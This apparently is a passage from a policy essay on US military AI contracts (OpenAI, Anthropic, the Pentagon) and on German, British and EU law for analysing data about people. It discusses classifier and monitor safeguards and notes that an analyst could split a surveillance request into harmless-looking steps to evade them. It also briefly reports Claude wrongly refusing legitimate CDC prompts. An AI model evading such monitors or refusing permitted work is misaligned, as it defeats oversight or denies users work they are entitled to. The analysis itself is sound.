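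In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Jake Laperruque (2026) of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that if all mass surveillance were illegal, Anthropic's exception would not have restricted the military any further. Laperruque infers from the Pentagon's refusal that the government thinks some mass surveillance is lawful, and that purchased data was probably central to the dispute. However, the government could have refused even a redundant clause because agreeing to it would have given Anthropic a say in what the clause meant.

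The Pentagon's second argument was its better one. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses Anthropic's executives. The Pentagon also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that getting an exception to one of its limits would require calling the company in real time. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the executive's questioning made him doubt whether the software would keep working.

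Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, takes the same view. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that this included the operation its executive had asked about, and he had also offered to help the military move to another supplier. He defended the surveillance limit partly on technical grounds, warning that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

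The Pentagon's objection is strong against a supplier that approves missions one at a time, but weaker against a rule stated in advance, because the military can read the rule and buy elsewhere. But a ban on "mass surveillance" is too vague to be a complete rule. Somebody still has to decide whether analysing 500 Americans' phones is "mass", and an officer who needs an answer that night will not want to ask the supplier.

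### OpenAI's clause, word by word

OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a term that lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The original contract also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". The EFF asked what "unconstrained" meant and who would decide. The phrase "private information" was a bigger problem because it arguably excluded any data that brokers sell.

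After protests by users and employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Michael to rework the deal. Altman conceded that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* reported on 2 March that the two sides had agreed on new language but had not yet signed it.

The first of the amendment's two sentences bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. The second states that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of such people, including by buying or using commercial data about them.

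| Words in the amendment | What they clearly cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with applicable laws" | Surveillance that is already illegal | Whether lawful surveillance is allowed after all |
| "Intentionally", "deliberate" | An analyst who sets out to follow an American | Americans whose records arrive mixed with foreigners' |
| "U.S. persons and nationals" | Citizens and permanent residents | Foreign students, visa workers and unauthorised immigrants living in the country |
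| "Tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" | Following someone over time | A single search of records the military already holds |
| "Commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" | Named records from a broker | Records with a code instead of a name |
| "The Department understands" | How the Pentagon read the clause in March 2026 | What happens if it changes its mind |

The amendment is stricter than Anthropic's exception in one respect. It prohibits domestic surveillance whether or not it is "mass", so following one American would violate it. It also explicitly mentions commercial data, which the Pentagon's definition of surveillance leaves out.

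Critics object mainly to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The EFF notes that the government has for years described its mass collection of Americans' messages as incidental to spying on foreigners. Laperruque makes the same point about purchased data, citing the Muslim prayer app whose location data Special Operations Command bought. If 1 per cent of the app's 98 million users were American, the military obtained data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberately" tracking anyone.

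A second objection concerns the word "surveillance", which the government has long applied only to collecting data, according to Laperruque. The government maintains that the FBI isn't conducting surveillance when it looks for information about a particular American in messages it already holds. "Tracking" and "monitoring" might cover such searches, but the laws the contract cites generally don't define either word.

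### Three invented uses

Suppose a supply officer at an army base asks OpenAI's system to list everywhere Ruth went last month, using phone records bought from a broker. The amendment prohibits this because the officer is acting deliberately, Ruth is a U.S. person, and the request is clearly for tracking. A Pentagon lawyer could still argue that "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to illegal surveillance, and that buying the records was legal. But that reading would give the amendment's reference to commercial data almost no effect, so a court would probably reject it.

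In the second, harder case, troops are about to deploy to an American city, and an analyst searches a purchased dataset for phones that were at the last three protests there and asks which owners are likely to attend the next one. This is a realistic worry, since Just Security reports that Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six cities in 2025 to police protests.

On an ordinary reading, the amendment prohibits this search too, because the analyst is deliberately looking for protesters and phones in an American city mostly belong to Americans. But the Pentagon could argue that it already held the data, that one search is not "monitoring", and that a list of advertising identifiers isn't "identifiable information". The last claim is weak, because an analyst can often identify a phone's owner from where the phone is at night. Together, these arguments might still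 make OpenAI hesitate to accuse its customer of a breach.

In the third case, a command in the Middle East has location records for two million phones in the region and asks the system to find people who regularly visit a militia's base. About 20,000 of the phones belong to American aid workers, journalists and contractors. The amendment almost certainly allows this search, because nobody set out to follow Americans. The system could still produce a pattern of life for an American journalist who had interviewed the militia several times.

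If the analyst then asked where that journalist had been since returning to Ohio, the search would become deliberate. Whether the clause prohibited that search might depend on whether the Pentagon treated it as new surveillance or as a query of data it already had. A better clause would address such searches explicitly, for instance by prohibiting any search meant to find information about a U.S. person unless a judge has approved it.

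### The promise about intelligence agencies

OpenAI also says the Pentagon has affirmed that "intelligence agencies like the NSA" will not use its services without a new agreement. Laperruque calls this a meaningful restriction, because those agencies buy a lot of data and have vast surveillance powers, and the NSA has a history of legally dubious mass surveillance. But OpenAI quotes no contract term for this promise, and there are some obvious ways around it. Intelligence officers serve on joint task forces with other military staff, who might have access to the system. An agency could also ask another part of the Pentagon to run a search for it.

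It can also be difficult to tell which work counts as intelligence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, explains that Title 10 of the US Code governs military operations and Title 50 governs intelligence work, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) does both. An OpenAI official reportedly said that the contract excluded Title 50 work. If the exclusion depends on the type of work rather than the agency, the DIA might be able to analyse purchased phone data to support a military operation.

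### How OpenAI answers its critics

OpenAI's first answer is that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it. How reassuring this is depends on what the Pentagon counts as mass domestic surveillance, although the amendment goes somewhat beyond the Pentagon's definition by referring to purchased data.

OpenAI's second answer is that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, so a later, looser law would not loosen the contract. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the policies from changing. The published wording supports OpenAI's claim better on weapons than on surveillance, because it cites the 25 January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but lists the surveillance laws without specifying a version.

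Laperruque points out that the executive branch has never published its full reasoning on why buying location data complies with the Fourth Amendment. OpenAI has therefore agreed to allow "all lawful purposes" even though the government's view of what is lawful may be partly secret.

OpenAI relies most on technical controls. It runs its models in its own cloud deployment with what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers that flag or block prohibited requests. OpenAI employees with security clearances also work alongside military users. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

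Laperruque asks why the Pentagon, having just rejected Anthropic's limits, would accept the same limits from OpenAI with stronger enforcement. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about ‘mass surveillance’ in the first place", and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas". Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's clause starts from what the law allows and records the Pentagon's own understanding of the law. The military could sign that without conceding that a supplier may prohibit something lawful. If this is why it signed, the clause gives OpenAI less protection than it appears to.

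### The government's own rules

OpenAI's contract requires intelligence work to comply with Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, but complying with the order does not rule out mass surveillance. The order and the Pentagon's procedures under it let the military collect information about foreign governments, organisations and people, including terrorists and drug traffickers. They restrict spying on Americans but allow agencies to collect Americans' data incidentally. Laperruque cites three programmes under the order, CO-TRAVELER, Dishfire and SOMALGET, that gathered data on millions of people.

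Agencies can also interpret the requirement of a foreign purpose broadly. Just Security notes that the Trump administration has designated some foreign groups as terrorist organisations, which could let agencies investigate Americans with even a slight connection to them. The Army set a precedent during the Vietnam War, when it used some 1,500 agents to watch anti-war and civil-rights groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

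In 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security, with a framework of safeguards. Just Security considered it an important step but thought it gave agencies too much freedom to decide whether to apply those safeguards and relied almost entirely on the agencies to police themselves.

President Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) forbids national-security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds no limits on practices that agencies already consider lawful, such as buying data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)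 that the document "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

Trump left the details to a governance policy that officials were supposed to issue within 90 days, by 3 September. He also ordered a classified annex, so the public will not see all the rules.

The memorandum is much more specific about suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. OpenAI's classifiers seem to conflict with the policy, because a classifier that blocks a prohibited search prevents a use of the system. The Pentagon might distinguish between blocking one request and shutting down the whole system, but the memorandum does not make that distinction.

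### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may "manipulate" a system |
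| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Judge set the designation aside | Judges upheld it, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found little sign that officials feared sabotage, since Michael was still trying to close a deal after he wrote the memo. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic.

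The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had to apply the broader 2018 law. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic might be unable to alter a deployed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't use an old version forever. The judges also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

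Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at saboteurs who use deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and risking the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include technology companies that could face such demands, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It notes that the majority defined "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it.

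Under those definitions, the majority's reasoning could apply to all eight of the Pentagon's suppliers, because every AI company trains its models and could train the next one to refuse something. Anthropic differed in saying openly what it would not allow. Katsas and Rao argued more convincingly that the Pentagon has to plan for versions it has not yet tested, though Lin's record shows that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

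The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. Anthropic remains excluded under the 2018 law. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

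Neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI to analyse purchased records about Americans. In a June brief supporting Anthropic, the ACLU and other groups argued that AI companies need to speak out about such uses because privacy laws are weak (MLex (2026)).

### Who would notice a breach?

If an analyst on a classified network broke one of these contracts, the people whose data was used, the press and the courts would not find out, and the supplier might not either. Lin's ruling shows that Anthropic had no access to the military's prompts. A monitor gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic's surveillance limit therefore depended entirely on the military keeping its promise.

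This weakens both sides' arguments. Anthropic could hardly have cut off Claude in the middle of an operation, as Michael feared, because it had no way to reach the deployed model. It also could not have assured the public that the military was keeping its promise. If someone had used Claude to profile protesters, Anthropic would have learned of it only from someone inside the government.

OpenAI is therefore right that a usage policy alone is a weak safeguard. A classifier in its cloud could easily detect a request to list Ruth's movements. A request to sort 10,000 device codes by how often they appear at three sets of coordinates would be harder to detect. The classifier could check whether the coordinates are in the United States, but the request might not show whether the data came from a broker or whether the devices' owners are Americans. An analyst could also divide the job into steps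 that look harmless, as Li did to get a model to identify anonymous scientists.

A correct alert helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's cleared staff could tell colleagues with the same clearance, but they couldn't disclose a classified search to the public. The company would have to decide whether an ambiguous clause prohibited the search and whether to confront a major customer. After what happened to Anthropic, it would have good reason to give the Pentagon the benefit of the doubt.

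A developer can also train the model itself to refuse. This would have suited Anthropic's arrangement, because a model can refuse a request on a network that its developer cannot see. Refusal works before harm happens and doesn't depend on an employee reporting a breach. But a model, like a classifier, can fail to recognise a disguised request, and it can also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

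Refusals have also become legally risky for suppliers. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, training a model to decline lawful requests could count as manipulating a product to deny its function. At the May hearing, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and the two judges in the majority suggested that such unpredictability could justify treating a model as a risk. A supplier would be safest clearing every refusal with the Pentagon in advance, but the Pentagon could then reject the most important ones.

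An outside inspector with a security clearance could do more than the supplier. The system could log every search of data about Americans and the reason for it, and the inspector could examine a sample and report the totals to Congress. The FBI's published counts of its searches for Americans in Section 702 data show that this is feasible even for secret work. Congress could require such logs from every agency and supplier, whereas a contract binds only the company that negotiated it.

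## German and British rules on analysing data the state already holds

American law mainly regulates how an agency obtains a record, and puts far fewer limits on what the agency then does with it. Germany and Britain regulate the analysis as well. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (the Bundesverfassungsgericht) treats joining records that the police already hold lawfully as a new intrusion that needs its own justification. Britain requires its intelligence agencies to get approval before they keep large datasets about people, most of whom are of no interest to them, but in 2024 it relaxed the rules for data in which people expect little privacy.

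### A plate scan that finds nothing

San Jose keeps every plate record for 30 days, but Bavaria's police delete almost all of theirs immediately. Their cameras covertly record each plate with the place, time and direction of travel, and software checks it against a hot list drawn up for each operation. The system erases the record if the plate isn't on the list. When the software reports a match, an officer checks the photograph and deletes the record if the software misread the plate.

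A driver with homes in Bavaria and Austria sued anyway. A lower federal court ruled that the cameras did not affect his rights, because his plate was on no list and could never produce a correct match. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) rejected this, holding by five votes to two that a scan interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate the camera records, even if the system deletes the record seconds later. This departed from the court's own 2008 ruling.

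The right to informational self-determination protects people against the state collecting and using data about them without good reason. It covers number plates, even though anyone can see them, because the police can use a plate to look up the owner's name and address. The court wrote that because computers can link any record to others, "there simply is no insignificant personal data".

An interference can still be lawful. German judges find an interference easily and then ask whether it is proportionate, whereas US cases are often decided by whether police conducted a "search" at all. Here the Federal Constitutional Court counted the quick deletion in the police's favour, but counted against them that the cameras scan an indefinite number of people who have given no cause for suspicion.

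Bavaria could therefore keep using its plate readers, but only to protect interests of considerable weight. Police also had to document their reasons for each use, and random checks needed a clear connection to the border. Parts of Bavaria's law did not meet these requirements.

### What Hesse's police put together

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, Palantir's data-analysis software, and named its version hessenDATA. Officials argued that police could miss signs of serious crime because their records were in separate systems. They pointed to the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that killed people across Germany for years before police identified it.

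The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment *Automated data analysis* (16 February 2023) lists three databases that the software drew on automatically: one for criminal investigations, one for preventing future crimes, and a case-management system that covered all kinds of police work. Police could add phone records, the contents of seized phones and, with a court order, data from social networks. About 2,100 people had access to the software, and they used it in about 14,000 cases a year.

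The judges were most worried about the case-management system, which included witnesses, people in traffic accidents and people who had reported crimes. When the court asked how police excluded irrelevant people, Hesse's interior ministry answered that nobody in the system was "uninvolved", because having a record there made a person involved. If Ruth lived in Frankfurt and had once reported a stolen bicycle, she would be in the system and, by the ministry's reasoning, a subject of crime-prevention analysis.

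### Why joining the records is a new intrusion

German law ties police data to the purpose for which it was collected. Police may reuse a record as a lead in the same kind of work, but they need a new legal basis to use it for a different purpose. The court asks whether they could lawfully collect the data again for the new purpose by equally intrusive means. The rule is stricter for recordings from a bugged home, which police may reuse only against an acute danger or one they can already identify from specific facts.

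hessenDATA made these rules hard to follow. Police were not labelling records with their origin, so the software could mix information from a wiretap with an ordinary accident report, and an officer might not be able to tell.

Better labels would not have solved the whole problem. The court explained that the purpose rules date from a time when officers read and compared records themselves, which limited how many they could check. Software removes that limit and can combine scattered entries into a profile of someone's movements, habits and relationships that the police did not have before. The judges treated this new knowledge as a separate possible harm that could be worse than the original collection.

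The same limit had protected most people in Baltimore from the aerial analysts. The U.S. Supreme Court used a related point in *Jones* and *Carpenter* to decide when police need a warrant to obtain location records, while the German court applied it to records the police already held.

The judges accepted that the software served a legitimate purpose and that less intrusive methods would not find the same leads equally well.

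### The threshold depends on the data and the method

Instead of setting one rule for all software, the court made the conditions stricter as the analysis becomes more revealing.

| What the law lets the software do | When police may use it |
|---|---|
| Build detailed profiles from almost any data | Only against an identifiable danger to life, liberty, the security of the state or something equally important |
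| Carry out less intrusive analysis, within clear legal limits | Against an identifiable danger of a fairly serious crime, or earlier if life or something equally important is at stake |
| Find only what officers could realistically find by hand, more slowly | Whenever the use complies with the purpose rules |

Police can establish an "identifiable danger" without proving that an attack is imminent, but they need specific facts. These facts must indicate what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is involved, at least well enough to aim the search at those people.

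If an informant reported that two known extremists had bought chemicals and were discussing an attack on Frankfurt's main station this month, police could use even the most powerful analysis on the pair. If an officer instead asked the software to find everyone in Hesse whose records resemble those of past attackers, the search would be unconstitutional under a broadly worded law, because the officer would have no expected incident and no suspect. The court reasoned that a search based on fewer known facts is more likely to lead police to people who have done nothing, which also follows from the arithmetic of false alarms.

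Lawmakers can let police act earlier if they make the tool weaker. They can leave out data about witnesses and victims, exclude biometric data, delete records sooner, or make officers add each file by hand. They can require every search to start from a known fact, or let the software identify dangerous places but not dangerous people. The court insisted that the statute contain the basic limits and that the police publish the detailed criteria. People rarely learn that software has analysed their records, so they can't bring the lawsuits that would normally clarify a vague rule.

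Hesse and Hamburg had set almost no limits of this kind. Hesse said its police always started from a crime, or at least a suspicion of one, and expected similar crimes to follow. Hamburg's police had never used their power. The court answered that a law must be judged by what it permits, even if the police don't intend to go that far or the technology doesn't yet exist. This is sensible because software often improves much faster than parliaments revise the rules. A law that looked harmless in 2019 because no program could read a million police reports would no longer look harmless now.

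### What the judges said about self-learning systems

The court was particularly wary of self-learning software. In a conventional search, an officer writes the profile and can explain why it includes a certain car or address. A self-learning system can refine that profile or create a new one, then use its own results in the next stage of analysis. It may end up rating how dangerous a person is, for reasons that neither the officer nor a judge can reconstruct.

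The judges also warned about discrimination and about software from private companies or foreign states, which could let outsiders secretly manipulate or read the data. They did not ban such systems, but police may use them only with special procedural safeguards. If lawmakers want police to analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, the statute must explicitly exclude self-learning.

Large language models are most useful for the open-ended searches that the court trusts least, such as looking through a million reports for people who might be planning violence. A department could more safely use one to find every report that mentions a particular suspect, including those that misspell the name. The court did not decide which safeguards would be enough, because it found the other complaints inadmissible and reviewed only the threshold for crime prevention.

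### Palantir in the states and the federal bills

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) reports that Hamburg's crime-prevention power was void. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023, but only after a particularly serious crime, and only if police expected similar ones that would endanger lives or the state. An officer had to justify each use in writing and leave out data from wiretaps, undercover agents and other intrusive methods.

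The judgment made German states rewrite their laws but did not stop the spread of Palantir's software. Hesse passed a revised law in 2023 and kept the software. Bavaria's interior minister announced on the day of the judgment that the state would write a legal basis for its own system, VeRA, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Bavaria adopted that legal basis in 2024. North Rhine-Westphalia also uses Palantir's software, and Baden-Württemberg signed a contract for it in 2025 before its parliament had authorised police to use it.

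GFF, a civil-liberties group that brought the Hesse case with three other organisations, filed a complaint against Bavaria's law in July 2025. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why lawmakers have made so little use of the limits the court described, above all the choice of which databases to include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects to police copying data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before anyone runs a search. The laws set no time limit for this pool and no conditions for adding data to it, which Botta considers enough to make them unconstitutional.

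The court gave that argument some support in October 2024, when it rejected federal rules on storing people's data in a shared police system, partly because they did not properly limit whose data could be stored or for how long. But a pool that copies its sources and removes whatever is deleted from them, as Hesse said its system did, is less troubling than one that keeps everything.

The federal government now wants similar powers. According to a paper from the Bundestag, the federal parliament, the cabinet presented several bills on 29 April 2026. They would let police analyse data automatically, match faces and other biometric data against the internet, and train AI models on personal data. One bill would cover the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police. The federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), a companion bill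 on criminal procedure, would allow analysis across separate criminal cases.

The German government justifies the powers by citing the steadily growing amount of data police have to handle (Bundesregierung, 2026). The left-wing newspaper junge Welt quotes Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt as saying the software can recognise patterns and reveal hidden connections. According to *Überwachungs-Software Palantir* (Joswig, 2026), he has not ruled out Palantir, although security experts have advised against it.

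Parliament's home affairs committee heard eight experts on 21 September. Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, reports that nearly all wanted changes, except those who spoke for the police. The BKA's vice-president, Martina Link, called the powers up to date and praised wording that does not tie police to one technology. A police union leader said the bill let officers retrieve sensitive data only for a specific reason. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at a federal college for public officials, called automated analysis probably the most powerful tool lawmakers had considered in 25 years and said the rules still needed basic work.

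Wording that fits any technology would let the police adopt new programs without a new law for each one. But it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 judgment, which says that a power is more intrusive when the statute doesn't limit its methods. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, adds that the criminal-procedure bill sets its thresholds too low and doesn't require a judge's approval. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, complains that the bills leave open how to prevent discrimination, keep humans in control and let people challenge the results.

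Opponents had gathered more than 167,000 signatures by the first parliamentary reading in July, according to Baack's *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (2026). On 20 October, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the analysis powers as planned. If parliament passes them, the Constitutional Court will almost certainly have to examine them.

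### Britain's bulk personal datasets

Germany's rules concentrate on the reason for a search, while Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 puts more weight on who approves the dataset. The Act covers the domestic, foreign and signals intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ). A bulk personal dataset, such as a passport register or a list of travellers, contains data about many people, most of whom are not of interest to the agency and are unlikely to become so.

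A parliamentary committee first made these collections public in March 2015. The next year, a tribunal ruled that the system had violated the right to privacy until that disclosure. Under the 2016 act, an agency needs a warrant to keep such a dataset. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. The warrant can cover one dataset or a whole class of them, and it lists the operational purposes for which staff may examine the data.

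The act also applies to qualifying datasets that an agency bought or downloaded free, so the American argument that a willing seller makes a warrant unnecessary would not exempt a British agency. But the judge only approves keeping the dataset and does not have to approve each search, so once an agency has a warrant for a travel database, an analyst can look up Ruth without returning to the judge.

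The agencies complained that these rules treated a public archive much like a secret file. They wanted large amounts of ordinary text and images to train machine-learning models, and noted that companies and universities could already use the same material freely. A model needs millions of examples to learn to translate a dialect or recognise a place in a photograph, and the people who appear in them may be irrelevant to the task. David Anderson, a senior barrister who reviewed the proposal in 2023, supported lighter rules.

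The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 added separate British rules for bulk personal datasets in which people could have "no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". To decide whether a dataset qualifies, an intelligence agency must consider the nature of the data, whether the people in it made it public themselves, whether an editor or professional controlled its publication, and how widely known and used it already is.

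| | Ordinary bulk dataset | Dataset with low or no expectation of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | A minister | The head of the agency, or someone acting for them |
| What a judge approves | The warrant | The individual dataset, or a whole category in advance |
| What it must be needed for | National security, serious crime or related economic interests | Any of the agency's functions |
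| How long approval lasts | 12 months | 12 months |

Once a judge has approved a category of datasets, such as published news articles, the agency can add further datasets that fit it without asking the judge about each one. This saves time on harmless material, but the strength of the safeguard then depends on how narrowly the judge defines the category.

Privacy groups including Liberty, Big Brother Watch and Privacy International opposed the change. They argued that the new test was vague and that people don't give up their privacy whenever they post online. Lermen and colleagues' experiment on Hacker News users supports their argument. Each of a user's public posts might fall under the lighter rules, but software could combine the posts to identify the user.

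The agencies' case is good for training, where nobody needs to look up a particular person. But the act doesn't limit the lighter rules to training, so an agency could also use the same files to investigate people. Parliament could have allowed training under light rules and required a full warrant before anyone searched the data for an individual. The German court would probably object to the test itself, because it held in 2018 that data does not lose its protection just because it is public.

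### A year of British number plates

The Bundesverfassungsgericht noted in 2008 that plate recognition was first developed in Britain, which was then probably its heaviest user in the world. British police now send their readings to a single national system. They report more than 60 million records a day, and national standards let them keep ordinary records for 12 months. At that rate, the system would hold about 22 billion records at a time, an average of about 550 for each of the roughly 40 million vehicles on British roads.

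No statute was written specifically for this system. Police rely on their general powers, data-protection law and national standards. Officers don't need a judge's approval to search it. The bulk-dataset rules bind the intelligence agencies, not the police.

Because Britain keeps the records for a year, detectives who find a body after four months can still check which cars passed nearby, which Bavaria's police could not do. But a year of almost every driver's movements is far more than the month of records that led Judge Hill to require a warrant in Oklahoma, and it would make Ruth's weekly visits to the clinic easy to find.

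### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act regulates some of these systems directly, although it doesn't apply in Britain. It bans software that uses only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. It also bans collecting images of faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database.

That second ban has become a problem for Germany's bills. Link told the committee that the BKA could use an outside service such as PimEyes, a face-search website, because the AI Act stops police from collecting the images themselves. Köver replies that those services violate the same ban. Parliament's research service and an opinion commissioned by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch both concluded that a face search of the internet needs such a database. If they are right, outsourcing the database means the supplier violates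 the ban instead of the police.

Pfeffer (2026) explains in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police data-analysis tools will often count as "high-risk" under the act. The duties for high-risk systems include keeping logs, testing for accuracy and having a person oversee the system. EU data-protection rules for police also generally forbid fully automated decisions that seriously harm someone. An officer who glances at an alert before stopping a car may satisfy that rule without providing much protection.

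The EU's AI Act exempts systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and EU data-protection law also excludes national security. A police force that uses a program to look for terrorists must therefore follow the AI Act, but an intelligence agency could run the same search with the same program and be exempt. However, the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that EU law applies when a government orders phone companies to hand over data, even for national security.

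National law has to cover the rest. Germany's constitution binds its intelligence agencies, and the 2023 judgment took several of its standards from a 2020 ruling on foreign surveillance. British data-protection law has a separate part for the intelligence agencies, but they can claim exemptions from much of it on national security grounds, and a minister can sign a certificate to support the claim. The judicial commissioner is therefore the main outside check on those agencies' datasets.
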